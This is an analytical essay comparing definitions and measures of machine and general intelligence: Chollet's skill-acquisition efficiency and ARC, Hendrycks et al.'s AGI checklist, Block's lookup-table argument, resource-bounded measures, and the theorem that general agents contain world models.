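Chollet, who was then at Google, concluded that a measure of intelligence has to assess how a system acquires skill, because developers can give a system any amount of skill by building in the answers or supplying unlimited data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game.

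He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, over a stated scope of tasks. In slightly simplified notation,

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task.
- ω is the value that people place on reaching that level. Chollet calls it subjective.
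- C is a curriculum, the series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that often fails gets a lower score.
- P stands for priors. It is the share of the shortest good solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience. It is the amount of relevant information that training offers the system and that is still new to it, again as a share of the solution's length.
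- GD is generalization difficulty. Take the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is the share of the shortest good solution that is still missing from these two.

Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 20 of those bits. The first learns the remaining 80 the first time it encounters them, while the second has to encounter much of that information repeatedly. A third system has the whole solution built in. All three end up equally skilled.

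| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Legg and Hutter would give the three systems similar scores for this task, differing only by the reward the learners lost while learning. Under Chollet's formula, the third system scores zero because it never had to deal with anything its developers hadn't foreseen.

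In Chollet's formula, a task has high generalization difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the training examples fails on new ones. He illustrates this with points on a line. A system learns that the answer is "no" at −0.75 and "yes" at 0.15, and is then tested at −0.1, where the answer is "yes". The shortest rule that fits the training points is "yes above zero", which gets the new point wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer from the nearer one gets it right. But in Legg and Hutter's puzzle about 2, 4, 6, 8, the simplest rule gives the expected answer, 10. The puzzle's generalization difficulty is therefore about zero, and solving it adds almost nothing to anyone's score, although finding the rule seems to take some intelligence. Chollet concedes that his definition may seem counter-intuitive here.

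The formula also needs a reference machine to measure program lengths. The choice of machine matters less here than it does for universal intelligence, because P and GD are fractions. If changing machines alters lengths by at most 1,000 bits and the solution is a million bits long, P and GD change by about 0.002 at most. E is more sensitive to the choice, because it sums a difference over every step of training, so the errors can accumulate.

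### Why not every task?

Chollet rejects a universal scope, and much of his argument is that human thinking is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They pack flat shapes together well and solid ones less well, and are effectively unable to handle four dimensions.

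He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If people took tests of running, swimming and throwing, the results would probably correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. This wouldn't mean that a fit person could cope with the surface of Venus. Psychologists extract g, the general factor of intelligence, from test results in the same way, and it covers only tasks that humans can attempt.

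These points show that humans might do poorly on a universal scale, but Legg and Hutter already accept that, and it isn't a reason to reject the scale. Chollet's better reason is that the value of any scope is subjective, and that people can currently make meaningful assessments only of tasks relevant to humans. He concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." "Legitimate" seems right, but "necessary" is too strong, because his own formula works for any scope that someone can specify.

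A comparison between humans and machines is also unfair if one side starts out knowing more. Chollet therefore wants tests to assume only what humans know innately, and takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, go on existing when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
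- **Numbers.** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space.** Things have distances, directions, insides and outsides.

He notes that other species, especially other primates, share most of this knowledge, so the list is less distinctively human than his argument suggests. The list also includes the ability to recognise agents. If the theory is right, people don't learn what an agent is from examples alone, because infants already expect some of the things around them to have goals.

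### The ARC tests

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, on these priors. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with no words or pictures of real objects. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or moving one shape until it touches another. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly, in at most three attempts. The first version had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles separately, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

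Chollet admitted that nobody had shown that success at ARC predicts success at anything else. He also thought that an interactive test, scored by how much feedback the test-taker needed, would fit his definition better. ARC-AGI-3, which uses games without instructions, is much closer to that kind of test.

Scores have risen quickly. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

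These scores are not calculated with Chollet's formula. The original ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, without dividing by the system's priors and experience. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text. If all of that text counts in the denominator, a model could match a person's score and still be far less intelligent by his definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, but it measures efficiency by cost, and Chollet's formula leaves out the cost of computation.

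*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This objection applies to the tests more than to the definition, which covers any scope. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions the definition itself. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says others may be valid too.

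### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use human beings as the standard more directly. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They consider humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues score each of ten abilities out of 10, and a total of 100 means AGI.

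| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now well behind the newest ones, so their total scores are a poor measure of current AI. The pattern of scores across abilities is more informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

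A human standard still requires choosing how much each ability counts. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97. If storing memories made up half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 32. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system with a total of 90 could still have no long-term memory. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up the scores lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5 would get zero, because it scores zero for storing memories.

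Taking human beings as the standard also requires someone to choose which human abilities count, and two schemes based on the same theory count different ones. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier version of the theory. They want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half the weight to sensorimotor tasks, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. Under that weighting, a system that averaged 0.9 on the other tasks and scored zero on the sensorimotor ones would get 0.45 overall.

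Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from Chollet over how much weight to give learning. One of their tests requires the system to infer a hidden sorting rule from "right" and "wrong" alone, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. They give it 1 point out of 100, compared with 2 for knowledge of history. Some of their questions are tied to one culture, such as naming the president of the United States, and they accept that their examples would need adapting for speakers of other languages.

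*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different difficulty, which is that neither Chollet nor Hendrycks and colleagues say whether performing tasks on request is enough. A system could get full marks without setting itself a goal, and Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that such a system was an agent.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that humans are a model of general intelligence. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that "AGI" is therefore a misnomer. He went further on a podcast in December 2025, which The Decoder covered in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis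 argued that brains are extremely general because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two ideas and hold that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, a real brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see what they are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who plays far worse than an ordinary computer program. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people.

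Their point about possible problems is easy to confirm. There are 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for sorting them into two groups. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of these rules can be described in 100 bits or less, so a learner limited to those would miss nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴. But the same is true of every finite learner, including any machine LeCun might build, so the argument doesn't show that humans are especially specialised. Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault, because with unlimited time, memory and data, even a cheap computer running a suitable learning program would count as extremely general.

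The useful way to compare real agents is by how wide a range of tasks each can learn with the resources it has. This is a matter of degree, and neither standard helps much with the comparison. Humans can learn far more tasks than crows can, though nowhere near all tasks. Chollet similarly calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, but Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is a contradiction in terms.

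They also reject universal intelligence, arguing that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter proposed it as a measure, and a measure can be used to compare systems even if none can get a perfect score. The objection would be a good one if they had proposed it as a goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns. They object to Chollet's use of human beings as a benchmark, but their own definition refers to humans three times, and without those references it would set no standard for how well the system has to perform. The definition also depends on which tasks are useful, which they leave for others to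 settle.

### An able but alien agent

A hypothetical deep-sea animal senses shapes through electric fields, tracks currents across hundreds of kilometres, and plans years ahead to reach food. It has no language and can't see colours. It would score close to zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues because it would fail at English, history and calculus, and it couldn't make sense of ARC's coloured grids. A human would do just as badly at finding food by the animal's methods.

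Chollet is aware of this problem. He observes that people credit an animal with intelligence for using tools but overlook the camouflage of an octopus, which is complex and adaptable but unlike anything people do. He doesn't deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value. His formula can also cover the ocean animal if someone adds its tasks to the scope and gives them some value. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to change their list to cover it.

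The animal's low score accurately measures how well the animal matches a well-educated adult, but not how intelligent the animal is. People will easily mistake the score for a measure of intelligence if the test has "general intelligence" in its name.

A human standard can also overrate an alien agent. A person who writes good essays and solves integrals can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, so an examiner doesn't need to check this in people but does need to check it in GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by testing each ability separately, and they warn that developers use long inputs and search tools to cover up a poor memory. They have practical reasons, such as the cost of very long inputs. But if an agent remembered everything it needed by keeping excellent notes, marking it down for lacking a human kind of memory would make the definition depend on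 how the agent works inside.

### Taking the humans out

For a long time the metre was the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. Since 1983 it has been the distance that light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Physicists chose that number to keep the length the same, but the definition no longer refers to the bar. Perhaps a definition of intelligence could likewise start from human beings and later stop referring to them.

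This works to some extent. "Can recall a list after a delay" and "can infer a rule from three examples" mention no species, and neither does a pass mark written as a number. Chollet's puzzles about objects, numbers and space would be easy to describe in this way. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues would be harder, since it includes English spelling, popular culture and a voice that sounds natural to people. Without those items, the list could be independent of an exemplar in the sense of naming no particular agent.

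The metre, however, needed only one number from the bar, whereas a list of abilities uses human beings to decide what to include, how much each item counts and how well an agent has to do. Deleting the word "human" leaves these choices in place and hides the reason for them. If someone proposed echolocation as an eleventh ability, the only reason to give bats no credit for it would be that well-educated adults are bad at it, and nothing in the list would state that reason.

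## Does it matter what happens inside the agent?

Universal intelligence depends only on an agent's policy. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one works out its answers and the other copies them from a list. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that an agent that only copied would not be intelligent, however good its answers were.

### Block's machine

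Block argued against a definition, inspired by Turing's imitation game, that counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever a judge types. He imagined a machine for a test that lasts an hour. Its programmers write out every conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible, and the machine stores them. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with those words and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that opens with all three lines so far, and so on.

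The machine would do as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from them. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, and called this view psychologism.

Psychologism doesn't tie intelligence to one material, since the right kind of processing may be possible in several. It also doesn't take human beings as the standard, because Block allowed that Martians might be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from people. But it does rule out one kind of internal processing, so a definition that followed Block would not be fully independent of material.

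Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. If the machine stores a 100-word response to each, every entry takes about 1,300 bits. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10³²⁰ entries. Leaving out the strings that are nonsense, which is most of them, still leaves too many. Legg and Hutter cite an estimate that English text carries about 1 bit of information per character. A hundred words take up about 600 characters, so about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, strings would remain.

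Nobody could build the machine, but Block only needed it to be conceivable. If a definition would count the machine as intelligent when it isn't, the definition is wrong about what intelligence is. A defender can reply that people's intuitions about such a machine are unreliable, because people probably picture something like a phone book, which could not hold a conversation for even a minute.

Choi also replies that no finite table could pass a thorough test. A judge can ask for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs, so a finite set of instructions that answers all such questions must contain a method of multiplying. This is correct, but Block limited the test to an hour, in which a judge can type only finitely many questions. Choi grants that the challenge still appears to apply to conversations of limited length.

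### Tables that score well

Legg and Hutter judge agents by performance alone and would accept a lookup table that performs well enough, but they object to some machines that pass tests. They point out that a machine could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of algorithms for shape puzzles, number series and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. Block's machine has a similar weakness. It can chat for an hour, but it can't continue after that or find its way through a maze. It would have low universal intelligence because it does badly in most environments, not because it is a lookup table.

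A larger table can do much better. According to Theorem 11 in Leike and Hutter's paper, computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy can get, and the proof uses lookup tables. If later rewards count for less, then for any small margin ε there is some number of rounds k after which all the remaining rewards together count for less than ε. For any policy, even AIXI, a table can store what the policy would do in each of the first k rounds, for every possible series of observations and rewards. After that, the agent always takes the same action, so its score differs from the original policy's by less than ε.

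Suppose each round's reward counts 0.95 times as much as the previous round's, and the margin is 0.01. Then k is 90. If the environment can send only two different signals in a round, the table needs about 2⁹⁰ entries, or roughly 10²⁷. With ten possible signals it needs about 10⁸⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem shows that these tables exist, but not that anyone could fill one in with AIXI's actions, which are incomputable. It also doesn't imply that a table behaves like a list of fixed habits. In the coin game, the entry for a history with many heads would be "guess 2", so from outside the agent seems to learn that the coins are biased, although the only thing that changes inside it is its place in the table.

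So universal intelligence gives the same score to a reasoner and to a lookup table that copies its behavior. Anyone who shares Block's intuition has to add something to the definition, and several researchers have proposed lowering an agent's score as it uses more resources.

### Charging for resources

Pei Wang has defended a definition of this kind since the 1990s. In his definition, an intelligent system adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory, and it must cope with tasks that arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and with information that nobody prepared it for. A complete lookup table doesn't qualify, because it already contains an answer to everything that could happen to it.

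In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed a measure called "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". It uses a weighted sum, as universal intelligence does, but divides what an agent achieves by the computing resources it uses. If one agent earns a reward of 0.9 with 1,000 units of computing, this contributes 0.0009 to its score. If another earns 0.6 with 10 units, this contributes 0.06, so the agent that earns less ranks far higher. Goertzel also replaced the weighting by program length with chosen weights for environments and goals, which makes it explicit that the measure depends on a chosen standard.

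Choi divides by the length of the system's description instead. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is the number of bits needed to describe the system, including its stored data, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. For multiplication, Choi counts one output for each pair of numbers. The table below follows that method, with 7 bits for each product in the smaller lookup table and 14 in the larger one.

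| System | Description in bits | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one-digit numbers | 700 | 6.6 | 0.0095 |
| Lookup table, two-digit numbers | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Multiplication method, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Multiplication method, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

The method includes the one-digit table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying. Its description stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit, while the density of a lookup table shrinks toward zero. Choi says a system "knows" a subject in the first case and only memorises it in the second. Block's machine has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

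This gives the verdict Block wanted, but it has odd consequences in other cases. The formula doesn't require correct outputs, because Choi treats correctness as a separate question. A program that repeats whatever anyone types therefore has an unlimited number of independent outputs and a tiny description, so it counts as knowing its subject and has a higher density than the multiplication method. Choi could answer that the program knows only how to copy. That is true, but then density can show which of two systems is more intelligent only if they do the same thing.

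The description length, C, also depends on how the system is described. Storing each number in a neural network with 16 bits instead of 32 halves C and doubles the density. A brain can be described at the level of its synapses or its molecules. Choi replies that the subject determines the right level, and that changing C by a constant factor never affects whether the density grows without limit. This preserves the distinction between knowing and memorising, but not the ranking of systems by density.

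### Are the limits superfluous or wrong?

Legg and Hutter extend their objection that such limits are either superfluous or wrong to a definition by W. D. Smith. His definition tests agents only on problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Legg and Hutter argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's definition could not reflect the improvement.

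This is a good objection to Smith, whose restriction limits which abilities count, but it is less effective against Wang. A chess program with a fixed list of replies has limited resources, like every real program, but it doesn't adapt to anything its programmers left out. Wang's condition excludes some real systems, so it is not superfluous.

Dividing by resources also matters, since it changes how systems rank, but the resulting measures seem to capture something other than intelligence. Choi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so for multiplication problems of any ordinary size, its density is far below that of a pocket calculator's program. Choi accepts this as a consequence of the brain's breadth. Most people would say that the calculator is more efficient, not more intelligent, which is why Legg and Hutter keep efficiency and intelligence separate. But doing so gives up the easiest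 way to exclude the table.

### From behaviour to a model

A definition of intelligence can also require certain things to happen inside the agent. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes, and learning from experience. They hold that an agent must build an internal model of its world to understand causes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent system doesn't need such a model, because it can keep looking at the world itself.

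Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tried to settle this by proof. They put no model into their definition of an agent. They assumed only that the agent is good at reaching many goals, and deduced that its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a probability that never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
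- A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

They define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from any one state to another. Someone with these probabilities could simulate the environment.

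Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A questioner who knows nothing about the door gives the robot a goal that requires it to press a red or blue button and then push the door ten times. If the robot presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The questioner sets this goal for every r from 0 to 10 and notes only which button the robot would press.

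| r | Chance that the door opens at most r times | Chance that it opens more than r times | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at 7. This happens only if the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the questioner learns roughly how sticky the door is without seeing it. With 1,000 pushes, the range would be only about 0.001 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment.

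The robot doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.5, it may succeed half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices at 6 and 7 can go either way. But it still has to press blue at 5 and red at 8, because the other button would do too badly. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

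For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 101, this limit is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. If the second agent keeps that failure rate on goals of depth 10,001, the limit falls to about 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals. The result is weaker for rare events. A perfect agent at depth 101 may be wrong by 0.014 about an event with probability 0.01, so it need not distinguish that event from an impossible one.

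### Short-sighted agents and an experiment

The theorem provides no useful information about agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities of different outcomes from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses correctly. Someone who wants water now and has two taps only needs to know which is more likely to work. She makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.5. In the door example, by contrast, the robot has to compare the likely totals over many pushes, which depend on how often the door opens.

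Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random moves, and the agents with longer records could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, which suggests that the method can work for such agents, at least in an environment this small.

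*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. First, it extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between red and blue would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

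The second covers agents that can't see what state they are in. In its proof, once the agent has pressed a button, moving at random works as well as anything else, because the agent will eventually push the door often enough and there is no deadline. Only the first choice requires any knowledge. The agent may even reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that the agent would not need to know its world if the goals were about what it observes. For example, if an agent always sees the same thing, its actions make no difference to whether it meets a goal about what it sees.

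### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had a similar idea in 1970. Their good regulator theorem is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

Richens and colleagues think the theorem shows much less. On their account, it assumes that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and proves, under several other strong assumptions, that such a regulator follows a fixed rule with no randomness. In the theorem, "model" means this rule, which may be to do the same thing in every state. If a room stays at 20 degrees whenever the heater is off, "always off" is a perfect regulator, but nobody could learn from it how the room responds to heating.

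Their own theorem avoids this problem because it requires success at many different goals. "Always off" can't warm the room when the goal is 25 degrees. An agent that can warm the room, cool it and choose sensibly between long plans has to act in ways that depend on how the room works.

### Does a lookup table contain a model?

The theorem allows the agent to be a lookup table. Richens and colleagues treat an agent as a rule that gives an action for every history and goal, and assume nothing about how it works inside. For the sticky door, one column of the table would list eleven first actions, seven blue and then four red. The questioner can recover the door's probability from that column as easily as from the robot, so the table contains a model of the door in the theorem's sense.

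In this sense, "contains" means only that someone could work out the probabilities from the policy. An astronomer could similarly work out the length of the lunar month from a harbour's tide table, but a sailor can use the table without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Their statement that a general agent "must have learned" the model goes further than this. A table filled in at random that happened to be right would satisfy the theorem, even though no learning was involved.

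*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the meaning of "world model" as "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use the term for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. A simulator produces predictions when someone runs it, whereas the column of blues and reds yields predictions only after the questioner's calculation.

Block could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that the table is intelligent. The theorem uses behaviour to derive a fact about the policy, which is the same for the robot and the table.

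The two do differ in size, which matters when an agent's resources are limited. Even in a world with only two states and two actions, there are 48 ways to write a single sub-goal, 2,304 ways to put two in order, and about 10⁶⁹³ ways to offer a choice among those pairs. Many of these amount to the same goal, but as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). The transition probabilities for the same world fit in a list of eight numbers. An agent of realistic size that handled every deep goal could not store a separate answer for each. An obvious alternative would be to store the eight numbers and plan with them. This is a good reason to expect real general agents to use their models, but it doesn't prove that they must.

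A more direct way to tell whether an agent uses a model or looks up stored answers is to change what it has stored. If the robot keeps the number 0.7 and plans with it, changing that number to 0.2 will change what it does for every goal that involves the door, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one answer. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks run similar experiments, in which they find the activity that represents the position in a board game, alter it, and check whether the network then plays as if the pieces had moved. Richens and colleagues warn that using such a test to prove that an agent has a model can become circular, because expecting the agent to adapt consistently comes close to assuming that it has one.

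A definition could require an agent to have a model that passes this kind of experiment. It would mention no species or material, and it would exclude Block's machine. But whoever applied it would have to look inside the agent, and they could classify two agents differently even if both behaved identically in every environment. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. Someone who wants to know what an agent will achieve can ignore the difference, as long as the table covers every case. Someone who has to rely on the agent after its environment changes would want to know whether it uses a model or a table, because correcting one number could update the robot, while the table could need new entries for every goal that involves the door.

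## Can a definition be judged without examining any agents?

Block rejected a definition of intelligence without examining any agents. He only had to describe a machine that nobody could build, but a chemist could not have refuted a definition of gold this way.

Proof is enough to settle whether a definition is coherent and what follows from it. Working out what score it gives a particular system requires the system itself or a complete description of it. It is much less clear what would show that a definition captures what people mean by "intelligent agent".

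### What proof can settle

We can reject some definitions without testing any agents. One example defines an agent's intelligence as the total reward it would earn in all environments, with no limit on the rewards. Alexander describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every round, whatever the agent does. Every agent would earn an infinite total there, so all agents would be equally intelligent under this definition. Alexander avoids the problem by admitting only environments in which every agent's total approaches a finite number, and Legg and Hutter avoid it by limiting the total to 1.

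A proof can also show how much depends on a choice that a definition leaves open, as Leike and Hutter's theorems did for the choice of reference machine. Alexander noticed another such choice while proving results about his own method of comparing agents. He thinks that if environments can give both positive and negative rewards, the ranking of two agents should depend on how willing we are to take risks. For example, one agent might gain 10 in half of all environments and lose 9 in the other half, while another gains 0.4 in every environment. The risky agent has the higher average, 0.5, but someone who has to rely on one of them in an unknown environment may well prefer the steady one.

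Some scores also follow from a description alone. Nobody could run AIXI, but it provably has the highest universal intelligence on its own reference machine. There is no complete description of a person or a crow, so somebody would have to test them.

No theorem shows that a high score amounts to intelligence. The proofs are just as rigorous for Hibbard's machine, on which the formula measures skill at chess.

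### Definitions and tests

Legg and Hutter want people to define a concept in its strongest and cleanest form, accept that every test of it will fall short, and then improve the tests rather than the definition. They model this on the definition of randomness, since a sequence can pass practical tests and still be regular. For example, the string 123456789101112… consists of the whole numbers written in order. In the long run, each digit makes up a tenth of the string and each pair of digits a hundredth, as in a string of random digits, and the string passes every test that only counts digits or blocks of digits. But a very short program can print it, so a definition that requires random sequences to be incompressible excludes it.

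Precise definitions of intelligence don't agree the way precise definitions of randomness do. A sequence has no significant regularity exactly when no program can compress it significantly, so these two definitions of randomness pick out the same sequences. Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, so it doesn't affect which infinite sequences count as random. For intelligence, a system with the solution to a task built in does very well on that task by Legg and Hutter's measure but gets zero by Chollet's, and changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

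Legg and Hutter do rely on one such agreement, which is that all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. This suggests that computation is not the product of one culture. It supports their choice of environments but not of weights.

They compare eleven tests and definitions, including their own, on twelve desirable properties, and admit that some of their ratings are debatable. The last column of this report's table adds a way to check each property.

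| Property | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence, not a part of it or something related. | Disputed |
| Informative | It gives a result that allows comparisons among many agents. | Read the definition |
| Wide range | It covers everything from very low to superhuman levels. | Work out the scores of fully described agents |
| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. | Read the definition |
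| Dynamic | It takes account of learning over time. | Read the definition |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species. | Work out which abilities raise the score |
| Fundamental | New technology and knowledge will not force people to change it. | Wait |
| Formal | It leaves no room for misinterpretation. | Read the definition |
| Objective | It does not rely on the opinions of human judges. | Read the definition |
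| Fully defined | It leaves nothing unspecified. | Look for open choices |
| Universal | It does not take human beings as the standard. | Read the definition |
| Practical | It leads to a quick, automatic test. | Build the test |

Most of these checks need no agent. The main exception is validity, which Legg and Hutter call the most important property of a formal definition. Psychologists check the validity of a human intelligence test by comparing its results with other signs of intelligence, such as later success at school. They need people to test and a prior idea of which signs matter. Legg and Hutter can't do the same for every possible agent, so they argue instead that if their informal sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments and each step from it to the formula are reasonable, the formula defines intelligence. This argument requires a reliable source for the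 informal sentence.

### Seventy-one definitions

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on other people's definitions. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. They find that the same features recur, and believe that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", express the same idea in different words.

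The sentence rests indirectly on examined cases, because many of these experts formed their views by studying people. Cyril Burt's definition, for example, is about children, and in it he explains that testers try to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry. Some definitions also fit the sentence badly. L. L. Thurstone identified intelligence with a capacity to inhibit instinctive reactions, and Howard Gardner with solving problems or creating products that a culture values. Another psychologist listed sensation, perception, association, memory, imagination, discrimination, judgement and reasoning.

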